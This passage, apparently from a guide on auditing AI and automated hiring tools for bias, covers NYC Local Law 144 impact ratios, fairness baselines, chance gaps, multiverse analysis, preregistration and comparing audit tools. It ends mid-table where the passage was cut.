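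New York City's final rule for Local Law 144 includes a partial remedy. An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must then justify the exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and selection rate. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lists this provision among the changes made after public comments.

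In the invented case, Pacific Islanders are 3.2% of the applicants, so the auditor has to include them. If only 15 had applied and nine had been selected, their selection rate would still be 60%, but they would make up only 1.6% of the applicants. The auditor could then choose whether to include them, and the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.70 with them and 0.84 without them.

The city's worked examples show how much a few applicants can change a ratio. In the first, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.80, at 0.789. They number 17 among about 2,570 applicants, and the tool selected seven of them. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Because they make up only 0.7% of the data, the auditor may exclude them. That would remove an unreliable number, but it would also leave the group with the lowest selection rate out of the ratios.

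The second example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", so the audit uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The 16 Hispanic men and the four Pacific Islander men tie for the highest share, at 75%. If the fourth Pacific Islander man had also scored above the median, the reference rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for every category whose own rate stayed the same would have fallen by a quarter. For White men, it would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.35. The exclusion wouldn't have applied, because four people are 2.4% of the sample of 168.

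The first example contains an error that matters to anyone using it as a template. Its table of combined categories lists 395 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 172, but its table of races lists 408, of whom it selected 204. The smaller counts would lower the Hispanic ratio from 0.97 to 0.84.

### Where the law stands

Local Law 144 is in force. The New York City Council passed it on November 10, 2021 (*Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, 2021), and enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. An employer may not use a tool if its last bias audit is more than a year old. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the city department responsible, which has more money and staff than before. The warning is about the department's work in general, not this law in particular.

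The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, plans to rescind those guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review, which noted that the agency had not yet issued the rule.

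The EEOC says its decision would not affect how other federal agencies apply the guidelines. The decision would not change New York's calculation either, because the city has its own rule. Employers there would still have to publish impact ratios, but without the EEOC's 0.80 threshold to help interpret them.

### Four standards of no bias

An auditor expresses a gap relative to a reference group and judges it against a standard, which sets how large a gap an unbiased model would have. In a hypothetical example, a bank fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on the bank's own examples, and the model's loan approval rate is then 6 percentage points lower for group B than for group A.

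| Standard | Gap under that standard | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 0 points | Its gap is 6 points too large |
| The bank's loan officers | 8 points | Its gap is 2 points smaller than theirs |
| The same model before fine-tuning | 5 points | Fine-tuning added 1 point |
| A statistical method fitted to repayment records | 2 points | Its gap is 4 points larger than the records support |

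Equal treatment is the natural standard for a matched audit, where the applications differ only in the applicant's name and nothing else could justify a gap in outcomes. It works less well when group membership is relevant to the answer. For example, a model that ignores sex when estimating breast cancer risk treats men and women equally, but its estimates are too high for men and too low for women.

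Human judgments are a useful baseline for a buyer who wants to know whether a model would do better than the people it replaces. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo failed the test of equal treatment, but its 2.12-point gap was about the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. The newer model favoured Black names by 3.01 points, which puts it about 5 points from the employers, who favoured white names. These comparisons are rough, because the employers and the models saw different applications. If an auditor defines fairness as matching human judgments, a model can pass by copying whatever bias people have.

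#### The unmodified model

A developer who has fine-tuned a model may want to know whether the training made it more biased. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) uses the unmodified model as the standard for this comparison. The method examines hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a sentence, so it does not need the models' answers. It measures whether the hidden states for sentences about a group are closer to those for positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", or to those for negative ones.

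Fine-tuning rearranges a model's hidden states, so the raw numbers from two versions are hard to compare. Jeliński and colleagues therefore described each sentence by how similar it was to 1,000 neutral sentences, which they ran through both versions. They then calculated

Δ*B* = *B*(fine-tuned) − *B*(unmodified),

where *B* is the group's closeness to the positive sentences minus its closeness to the negative ones. A negative result means that the group moved towards the negative sentences.

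To test the measure, the researchers trained versions of three open models on harmful and harmless data and blended them in steps. The shift in hidden states tracked the change in biased or toxic output in 15 of 18 settings, with correlations as strong as 0.84. The correlation was weakest for Gemma, the smallest of the three. The check takes about three minutes, so a developer could run it after every round of training and save the slower tests for versions it flags.

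A shift of zero doesn't mean the model is fair, because the unmodified model may already have been biased. Jeliński and colleagues found that training on harmless data sometimes reduced a bias that was there from the start. They also point out that a change in how a model represents a group is not in itself evidence of discrimination. In the bank's case, a comparison with the unmodified model measures only the 1 point that fine-tuning added and leaves out the 5 that were already there.

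#### The statistically ideal learner

Real records contain many fields that differ between groups without naming the group. A patient's neighbourhood or insurer, for example, may correlate with race and also help predict illness. If changing such a field changes the model's decision, the model may be biased or may be using evidence well. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tried to separate these cases by calculating how much influence each field should have.

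Wu and Xiao invented patients and asked four models which of two should have priority. Each patient had some fields that always predicted risk and others, the group-linked fields, that varied with a hidden group label. Wu and Xiao could set how much the group-linked fields predicted risk. They took one patient, replaced only the group-linked values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and recorded how much the model's probability of choosing that patient changed. They called this change the model's reliance on the group-linked fields.

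They then compared it with two standards. One was the rule that had generated the risks, which shows what a decision-maker with full information would do. The other was a Bayesian linear regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each field contributes to risk. They fitted it to the same 80 examples the models saw, so it shows what that limited evidence supports.

When the group-linked fields predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, while the models' ranged from 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Wu and Xiao then made the fields more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. The models' reliance barely changed, rising by 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the regression's when three of the models were pooled.

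| Group-linked fields | Reliance of DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reliance of the regression | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict nothing | 24 points | 0 points | 24 points |
| Predict risk strongly | 21 points | 23 points | −2 points |

An audit that checked only whether the decision changed would report nearly the same bias in both rows. By Wu and Xiao's standard, almost all of the bias in the first row is unjustified, while the amount in the second is about right. But DeepSeek probably got the second row right by luck, since it relied on the fields about as much when they were useless.

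Part of the excess came from the fields' labels. When Wu and Xiao replaced "level 1" to "level 4" with arbitrary two-letter codes that carried the same information, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance fell from 8.6 points to about zero. The models may treat a higher level as a sign of greater need even when the examples don't support this. Auditors working with real records could therefore start with ordered fields that vary between groups, such as income bands and deprivation scores.

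This standard has two serious limits. It requires a known outcome, such as a hospital readmission or a missed loan payment. No outcome could show how much a Nigerian life should count relative to an American one, so the standard can't be applied to exchange rates between nationalities. The standard is also purely statistical. A neighbourhood may predict missed payments even if the law forbids a bank to use it. Wu and Xiao leave open whether a given use is lawful or fair, and they describe their regression as one possible learner rather than the only correct one.

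### The gap that chance produces

Many audits, like that of Alexander and colleagues, summarise their results as the gap between the highest and lowest groups. Chance alone makes this gap larger than zero, and the gap grows with the number of groups.

| Number of groups | Expected gap from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.35 |

These figures assume that all the groups have the same true rate and that each measured rate has random error with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.1. That is the error in a "yes" rate near 50% with 25 answers per group. For two groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. It rises to 2.33σ for five groups and 3.47σ for 15. If an auditor finds a gap of 0.12 between two sexes and 0.33 among 15 nationalities, both are about what noise would produce, so the larger gap isn't evidence that the model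 is more biased about nationality.

The impact ratio has the same weakness. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection and each category has 100 applicants. With two categories, the lowest ratio will typically be about 0.89. With 14, the number of combined race and sex categories in New York's examples, it will typically be about 0.71. A tool with no bias would therefore usually fail the four-fifths rule. With 14 categories, each would need about 235 applicants for the typical lowest ratio to reach 0.80.

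Martorell and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether models refuse requests more in some languages than in others. They sent each model the same 576 power-related requests in eight languages and subtracted the refusal rate of the least refused language from that of the most refused. To find out how large this gap would be without any language bias, they shuffled the results:

1. For each request, take the model's eight verdicts, one per language, and reassign them to the languages at random.
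2. Recalculate the eight refusal rates and the gap between the highest and the lowest.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times. The average gap is the one expected by chance.
4. Subtract it from the observed gap, and count how often a shuffled gap was at least as large as the observed one. That share is the p-value.

Shuffling within each request preserves how often the model refused it. A request that the model refused in all eight languages adds the same amount to every language's rate, before and after the shuffle, so it can't create a gap. Only requests with mixed verdicts contribute noise. Auditors therefore have to calculate the chance gap separately for each model.

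| Model | Observed gap (points) | Expected by chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 20.0 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

The gap was significantly larger than chance in 20 of the 22 models analyzed. Martorell and colleagues had left out two other models because their Swahili answers were unusable. The direction of the gap varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 refused least in English and most in Swahili, while Grok 4.3 refused most in English. Averaged across all models, these differences mostly cancelled out, and the languages were at most 5 points apart for any type of request.

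*PowerBench* also has a control for its nationality results. For each pair of countries, Martorell and colleagues counted the requests whose verdict changed when the two swapped roles, and measured how one-sided those changes were, from 0 for an even split to 1 if all went the same way. Chance also raises this measure above zero, so an unbiased model would average 0.375 with only four changes. After subtracting the chance value, they found an excess of 0.14 when the two sides were the United States and China or their allies. For pairs of neutral countries, randomly assigned to the two sides, the excess was −0.004, which is close enough to zero to be good evidence that the correction works.

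Subtracting the chance gap is a sound way to test whether a bias exists, but it can understate how large the bias is. If two groups really differ by 0.30 and each rate has a random error of 0.1, the observed gap will average about 0.30, because noise rarely changes which group is ahead. Subtracting the chance gap of 0.11 would leave only 0.19. To estimate the size of the bias, an auditor can use half the prompts to identify the highest and lowest groups, then measure the gap between those two groups on the second half. If the differences are pure noise, the gap on the second half will average zero.

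## Preventing selective choice of comparisons

An auditor with 5 possible lists of groups, 3 sets of labels, 3 question formats, 4 baselines and 2 measures of the gap can run 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 360 versions of one audit. The groups, labels and formats change the prompts, but the baselines and measures change only the calculations, so 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 rounds of questions supply the data for all 360 versions.

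If a model has no preferences, 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false positive. This formula doesn't apply to the 360 versions, which aren't independent because they reuse many of the same answers. On average, though, about 18 of them would still show a "significant" gap, and the auditor could choose any one of those to publish.

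### Honest choices and forking paths

Selective choice of comparisons can happen without fraud. Suppose an auditor finds no gap between nationalities and decides that the labels were too formal. The auditor switches to everyday labels, finds a gap, and keeps them. The new labels may well be better, but the auditor wouldn't have looked for them if the formal ones had produced a gap.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such open choices "researcher degrees of freedom". To show how much these choices can affect results, they had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or another song. Using real data and legitimate statistics, they found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, after adjusting for the age of each student's father. The difference was statistically significant.

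They also simulated thousands of experiments with no true effect and counted how often a researcher with some freedom would find an effect at the 5% threshold.

| Researcher's freedom | Equivalent in an audit | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | Report ratings, rankings or a combined score | 9.5% |
| Collect more data if the first test fails | Send more prompts after a near miss | 7.7% |
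| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | The same | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions, or keep all three | Drop one of three groups | 12.6% |
| All four | All four | 60.7% |

Checking the results more often during data collection raises the risk of a false positive. A researcher who started with 10 observations per condition, tested after every new one and stopped at 50 or at the first significant result would find a false effect 22% of the time. An auditor who watches a gap update as the answers arrive, and can stop at any time, runs the same kind of risk.

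Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a p-value can be misleading even when a researcher runs only one test, if the data influenced the choice of test. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either explanation sounds reasonable, and the researcher can truthfully deny having searched for a significant result. But the p-value doesn't account for the other tests the researcher would have run if the data had been different.

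They add that this flexibility matters less when real differences are large and measurements are precise. Auditors can collect large samples, which reduce chance findings but don't make the 360 versions agree. Two versions can give opposite results that are both real, as with "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien", and no statistical correction removes the auditor's freedom to pick one.

### Fairness hacking

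*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how someone could exploit this freedom on purpose. They could keep the same measure of fairness and search for a group that gives the desired result, or keep the same group and search for a measure that does.

Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated both on a US survey of medical spending, using a simple model that predicted how much care people would use. For race, 4 of 12 fairness measures indicated bias against white people and the other 8 indicated bias against Black people. The survey also had 134 yes-or-no attributes that could be checked for bias. When they adjusted for that many tests, only one of the three racial gaps they checked remained significant, an 8.4-point gap in how often the model predicted high use.

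The adjustment targets chance findings, so it works against a search through groups but not against a search through measures, which can disagree even with perfect data. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, gave medium or high scores more often to Black than to white defendants who did not go on to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both races. Both claims could be true because the overall reoffending rates of the two groups differed. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of fairness hacking, but the case shows that whether a system looks fair can depend on the measure chosen.

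A vendor auditing its own product usually wants to find no significant gap, unlike a scientist, who usually wants a significant result. The vendor can easily get the result it wants by using few prompts, which makes a significant gap unlikely. A rule against selective reporting therefore has to cover reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

### Running every reasonable version

One remedy is to run all the reasonable versions and publish all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, named this approach. For an audit, it has four steps:

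1. List every decision that had more than one defensible option.
2. Combine the options into a grid and remove combinations that make no sense.
3. Run every remaining version, recording its choices and its result.
4. Find out which decisions move the result.

To draw a specification curve, the analyst sorts the results from lowest to highest, plots them with their margins of error, and marks underneath which choices produced each one. The table presents invented results this way for the city that wants to know whether its chatbot treats immigrants' repair requests fairly. The figures show how much more or less often the chatbot marks a request as urgent for undocumented tenants than for native-born citizens.

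| Gap, in points | Label | Instructions | Requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.1 | Illegal immigrant | First wording | Unclear cases only |
| −6.2 | Illegal immigrant | Second wording | Unclear cases only |
| −4.4 | Illegal immigrant | First wording | All |
| −3.9 | Illegal immigrant | Second wording | All |
| −0.9 | Undocumented immigrant | Second wording | Unclear cases only |
| −0.3 | Undocumented immigrant | Second wording | All |
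| +0.4 | Undocumented immigrant | First wording | All |
| +0.8 | Undocumented immigrant | First wording | Unclear cases only |

A critic could publish only the first row, and the vendor only the last. The median, −2.4, describes neither label well. The full table shows that the label matters most, that excluding clear-cut cases widens the gap for one label, and that the wording of the instructions hardly matters.

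In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied the method to algorithmic fairness. They trained models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, varying nine design decisions to get 61,440 models. They scored each model in 28 ways by varying only the evaluation: whether to compare white people with everyone else or every racial group with every other, whether to leave out small groups, and which of seven populations to test on. The score was the largest gap between groups in the rate of correct or false "yes" predictions, from 0 (fair) to 1 (completely unfair).

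For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model scored 1 under the standard evaluation and 0, the best possible score, under another. Much of this spread may be noise, because the smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the training data. With so few people to test on, one person's result can move a group's rate from 0 to 1. Even if the scores are unreliable for this reason, someone could still choose the most flattering one.

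A grid this large takes a lot of computation, but a random 1% of the 61,440 models was enough to identify the most influential decisions. In an audit, running the rounds of prompts takes the most resources, so it makes sense to calculate every baseline and measure but collect new answers for only a few label sets and formats.

### Multiverse analyses with language models

With language models, a multiverse analysis also needs repeated runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used eight sets of instructions to have GPT-4.1 judge which of two models had better answered each of 500 prompts. Rerunning the standard instructions moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts.

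Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, only 6.7 percentage points more than rerunning each of the two versions unchanged did on average. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, which also removed some other instructions, changed 41.6%, mostly by producing more ties. This was 28.2 points more than reruns alone changed. Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative versions in advance and repeating each one, because some are much noisier than others.

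*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used specification curves to test whether scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work, change the model's scores on safety tests, including one for social bias. A scaffold that splits each question into smaller tasks significantly lowered scores in all 18 versions of the main curve. For another scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, the main analysis found that scores fell by 0.8 points, but 74.2% of the versions in a wider, exploratory curve found a significant improvement. A reader who saw only one of those two results could have misjudged how firm it was.

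Language models can also analyse the data. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which covers 960 combinations of choices, includes them among the methods it compares. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents tried 4,392 analyses of one dataset on immigration and welfare. Agents with opposing personas tended to make different choices, so an auditor who gives the analysis to an agent should keep a log of everything it tries.

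Someone still has to decide which versions are reasonable. Short et al. (2026) note in *Multicurious* that researchers can often defend their choices but seldom have a strong theory behind them. An auditor could fill the grid with versions that favour one answer. One safeguard, proposed in the 2025 tutorial *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses*, is to ask many people to suggest the options. The grid should also contain only versions that answer the same question. "Does the bank's model treat groups equally?" and "Is it fairer than the loan officers?" need separate analyses because averaging their results would answer neither question.

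### What to fix before collecting data

In preregistration, the auditor instead commits to one version, or a short list, in a dated plan published before collecting any data. Khan and colleagues warn that people could cherry-pick designs to give a model almost any cultural profile, and they recommend preregistration for language models. Gringras registered a plan on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, and says the practice is almost unknown in AI safety evaluation.

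The plan has to be specific enough that two people working from it independently would run the same audit. A plan to "compare immigrants with citizens" still allows nearly all of the 360 versions. The auditor should specify the groups, their exact labels, the full text of the prompts, the option list, the rule on ties, the baseline, the model version and the number of prompts. Fixing the number of prompts in advance prevents the auditor from stopping when the results look favorable.

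The auditor should base the verdict on one primary comparison and state the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise, with a large enough sample, a model will fail the audit over a trivial gap. Gringras set this threshold at 2 percentage points, so the 0.8-point drop was too small to count even though it was statistically significant.

How an audit handles unreadable answers and failed statistical methods can also change the result, and both are easy to forget. In some of Gringras's tests, one scaffold appeared to lower a Gemini model's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as wrong, but to raise it by 0.6 points when the analysis left them out. An auditor can name a substitute method in advance in case the planned one fails. Gringras replaced the registered method with a simpler one, a secondary analysis by Rajput and colleagues never produced a usable fit, and Vohra and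 Ravikiran discarded an early version of their analysis after a failed fit left them comparing results from different methods.

Everything else can stay exploratory. An auditor who notices an unexpected gap between age groups should report it as something to test on new data.

### Two plans in practice

Rajput and colleagues froze their items, the added options and their analysis code before making the first measured call to Jev. They also computed a hash of the items, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For each of five hypotheses, they wrote down which results would lead to which verdict. For example, separate yes-or-no questions would count as a fix for list effects that didn't reduce accuracy only if the remaining shift was below 0.10 nats and the data ruled out an accuracy loss of 2 points or more. The questions met only the first condition, so the verdict was "not supported".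 Without the rule, the researchers could have announced a success and mentioned the lost accuracy later.

They first ran a pilot on 200 items to check four practical matters, such as whether enough texts were close calls, and kept those items out of the final tests. Readers must ask them for the preregistration, so nobody can check its date independently. Publishing the hash in a public registry beforehand would have made this possible while keeping the items secret from developers who might train on them.

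Vohra and Ravikiran's single primary test found no reversal between ratings and rankings, but its interval was wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported. Researchers can plan a study honestly and still make it too small to answer its question. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledged this limitation and ran five extensions, which they disclosed, tagged in the data and kept separate from the 36 planned comparisons.

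The gaps they planted to test the method are also worth copying. The smallest gap the method reliably detected was 0.25 places. They also included sets with made-up groups, so any bias detected there had to be a false alarm. However, they don't name a public registry, so readers have to trust their claim that the test came first.

### What preregistration achieves

Evidence from other sciences suggests that preregistered studies report positive results less often. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the trials published before 2000, about when registration became common, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, but just 2 of the 25 later trials did. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) studied registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Only 44% of these supported their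 first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers.

Neither comparison was an experiment, so other factors may have contributed to the differences. Medical care improved over the same decades, which left less room for new drugs to help. Psychologists may choose registered reports for claims they already doubt. The promise to publish a registered report whatever the result also removes the pressure to get publishable results, which remains under preregistration alone. The differences are large enough that selective reporting probably explains part of them, but we can't tell from them how much a registered plan would change an audit of a language model.

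Secretly running a study before registering it is a bigger problem in audits than in medicine. Researchers can't run a drug trial secretly in a few days, but all 299,463 of Rajput and colleagues' calls cost $6.79 in total. An auditor could run all 360 versions, choose one and then register it. Asking for a log of trial calls helps if the auditor is honest. To guard against dishonest auditors, the plan could apply to a model that the developer has not yet released, a public lottery held after registration could select the test items, or an outside party could run the audit.

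Models can also change during or after an audit. Rajput and colleagues set their program to stop if the service returned a different version of Jev. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because a different Gemini model had produced them. If the developer retires a model, the old result is weak evidence about its successor, but the auditor can easily rerun the same plan.

A registered comparison set can still be a poor one. Gringras registered 500 questions meant to test whether models tell users what they want to hear, then realised that the questions tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras registered replacements and kept the originals as a control. Registration made the change visible but didn't prevent the mistake. A vendor who compares only groups A and B could register that plan too, and readers would know only that the vendor hadn't chosen the groups based on the results. Critics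 therefore need to see the plan while there is still time to change it. Khan and colleagues also recommend red-teaming, in which someone deliberately tries to break the finding.

Finally, an auditor could register five plans and publish only the most striking result. A public registry doesn't stop this, but it lets readers find the other four plans.

### A plan for one audit

The city could register the following plan, with enough requests per label to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

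| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the chatbot mark repair requests as urgent less often for undocumented immigrants? |
| Groups and exact labels | Native-born citizens ("native-born citizen", "born in the US"); legal immigrants ("legal immigrant", "green card holder"); undocumented immigrants ("undocumented immigrant", "illegal immigrant") |
| Prompts | Send 1,600 past requests, without personal details, once with each of the six labels: 9,600 prompts. Attach the full text |
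| Option list | One request per prompt, in a new conversation |
| Answers and ties | "Urgent", "routine" or "unsure". Count "unsure" as routine, because the tenant waits either way |
| Unreadable answers | Retry once, then count as routine. Also report the result without them |
| Baseline | Reference group: native-born citizens. Standard: equal treatment, a gap of zero |
| Primary contrast | Share marked urgent for undocumented immigrants minus the share for native-born citizens, averaged over labels |
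| Smallest effect of interest | 5 percentage points |
| Verdict | "Gap" if the 95% interval excludes zero and all four pairs of labels agree on the direction. "No gap as large as 5 points" if the 90% interval lies within ±5. Report both if both hold, and "unresolved" if neither does |
| Statistical method | Difference in shares, with intervals from resampling whole requests |
| Model version | Record the exact version and stop if the service returns another. Repeat 300 prompts at the end |
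| Alternative versions | A second wording of the instructions on 400 of the requests, with one unchanged rerun of each wording |
| Exploratory | Legal immigrants, type of repair, prompts in Spanish |
| Trial calls so far | 400, on 50 requests that are not in the audit. Attach the log |

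## Making audits comparable across researchers

Two cities could each register a plan as detailed as this one, follow it honestly, and still not know whose chatbot treats immigrants more fairly. If their labels or rules on ties differ, a 3-point gap may not mean the same thing in both audits. Anyone who compares models using published bias scores has the same problem. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, tested how serious the problem is by running ten audit tools on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

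### Ten tools, ten models

All ten tools tested for gender bias about occupations, but in different ways. Marked Personas has the model describe an invented person. WinoBias tests which of two people in a sentence the model takes "he" or "she" to mean. BiasLab, the researchers' own tool, measures whether the model agrees with a statement and with its mirror image. The researchers also wrote a test called Hiring, which makes the model choose between two equal candidates.

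Eight of the ten tools detected bias. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, use questions about stereotypes that are so direct that the models nearly always gave neutral answers. The count of eight is generous because it is based on average absolute scores, which chance alone pushes above zero. On a stricter test, five tools showed bias in the same direction at least 95% of the time when their items were resampled. Marked Personas, WinoBias and an opinion survey showed a lean towards male stereotypes, while Hiring and BiasLab showed a lean towards women.

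The researchers then ranked the models from most to least biased on each tool and measured the agreement with Kendall's W. If *m* tools rank *n* models,

W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

*S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. If three tools rank models X, Y and Z as 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3, the totals are 4, 6 and 8, so *S* is 8 and W is 0.44. W is 1 if every tool gives the same order and 0 if all the totals are equal. Random rankings give an average W of 1/*m*, or 0.125 for eight tools.

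Guey and colleagues got a W of 0.07. Random rankings produced a W at least that high 83% of the time (p = 0.83), and only a value above 0.23 would have been significant. The test covered nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused every Hiring question.

The tools again agreed no better than chance on social class (W = 0.10). They did agree on age (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but the agreement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped tools on which models hardly differed.

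### Noisy tools or different constructs

A tool can rank models only if it would give much the same order with new questions. To measure this reliability, the researchers split each tool's items in half, scored every model on both halves, and correlated the two sets of scores. They adjusted the correlation because each half was shorter than the full test. Only WinoBias (0.57) and Hiring (0.56) were moderately reliable, and several tools had reliabilities around zero or below.

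Small item banks are part of the reason, since each tool had only 12 to 40 items. To raise a tool's reliability from *r* to a target *r*\*, the auditor has to make it longer by a factor of

*k* = *r*\*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *r*\*)).

| Tool | Items used | Reliability | Items needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 12 | 0.56 | 38 |
| Marked Personas | 40 | 0.39 | 248 |
| BiasLab | 32 | 0.11 | about 1,000 |

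These projections are rough. The 95% interval for Hiring's reliability runs from −0.54 to 0.97.

The models may also have been too alike to rank. To check, the researchers added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Reliability rose to 0.71 for Marked Personas and 0.22 for BiasLab, but the tools still didn't agree on a ranking, even among the six added models alone (W = 0.11, p = 0.68). Guey and colleagues conclude that the tools probably measure different underlying quantities rather than measuring the same one badly.

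The rival explanation is that the study was too small to detect agreement. The researchers accept that it could rule out only strong agreement, and their reliability figures suggest that it was even less sensitive than that. Noise limits how well two tools can correlate, even if they measure the same thing. The expected ceiling is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.21 for Marked Personas and BiasLab. If all eight tools measured one quantity with the reported reliabilities, counting negative ones as zero, the average correlation would be about 0.10 and W would be about 0.21. Because the threshold was 0.23, the test would probably have missed even complete agreement. The test with weaker models is also inconclusive, because it left out Hiring and WinoBias, the two most reliable tools.

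The observed W of 0.07 is lower than 0.21, which is some evidence that the tools measure different constructs. But the researchers had ranked models by the size of their bias and ignored its direction. When they included direction, W rose to 0.21 (p = 0.09). The published scores of four models on the three most reliable tools suggest why. Positive scores mean that a model favours men or matches stereotypes, and negative scores mean that it favours women.

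| Model | Marked Personas | WinoBias | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.33 | −0.48 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

The four models fall in nearly the same order on all three tools, from those that lean least towards men to those that lean most. Across all nine models, the rank correlations between the tools average about 0.5. But GPT-5.2 has the smallest bias of the four on the first two tools and one of the largest on Hiring, while Mistral Large has the largest on the first two and none on Hiring. Much of the disagreement between these tools is about where zero lies, not how the models are ordered.

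Guey and colleagues object that signed scores measure how far a model favours women, not how biased it is. The objection is fair for a buyer who wants the least biased model, but it also means that which model counts as least biased depends on the baseline built into each tool. The pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from three tools and nine models and does not hold in BiasLab, where Mistral Large has the score that most favours women. The study's practical conclusion that one small audit cannot rank models this similar is safer than its explanation.

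### What two audits have to share

To be comparable, audits must first measure the same construct, such as "whom the model would hire" or "what the model assumes about an unnamed nurse". Using the same format is not enough. Lukk reports that Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that 11 models favoured women and ethnic minorities in hiring, while Salinas and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on similar assessments and an overlapping set of models. Both studies had the models rate one candidate at a time.

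The audits also need a common rule on ties. Suppose a model picks group A in 30% of answers, group B in 20%, and calls the rest equal. A wins 60% of the time if the auditor drops the ties and 55% if the auditor splits them evenly. The auditor can't tell from these answers how the model would have chosen if the prompt had banned ties.

Whether a model is allowed to abstain can change an audit's result. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes two audits of Jev, a commercial decision model. One found no demographic effect and attributed this partly to a "don't know" option, which Jev chose in close cases. The other removed the option to abstain, and Jev picked stereotyped answers with a confidence of 0.79.

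Audits need a specific rule for handling refusals. Counting a refusal as unbiased rewards a model for not answering, and excluding refusals removes the model from the comparison, as happened to Claude Sonnet 4. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting "declined" as a separate outcome, next to the bias score.

A common baseline matters less if researchers release the models' raw choices, because anyone can then recalculate the results against another reference group or standard. Guey and colleagues published all the models' responses and their code, so a critic can rerun the ranking with or without signs. Raw choices can't correct for differences in the prompts, however. For example, an auditor who used the label "illegal alien" has no data on "undocumented immigrant".

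### Linking two audits through anchor groups

Researchers seldom want to use identical lists of groups, but they can make their audits comparable by including a few anchor groups, worded identically in every audit. Testing agencies similarly repeat some questions across versions of an exam to put all the scores on one scale.

Suppose two researchers audit the same model with pairwise questions. One compares Kenyans, Peruvians and Norwegians, and the other compares Kenyans, Peruvians and Vietnamese. Neither asks the model to choose between Norwegians and Vietnamese, but the groups the audits share, called anchors, make it possible to estimate that preference. The scores below are invented log-odds, and each audit has its own arbitrary zero.

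| Group | First audit | Second audit | Second audit after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
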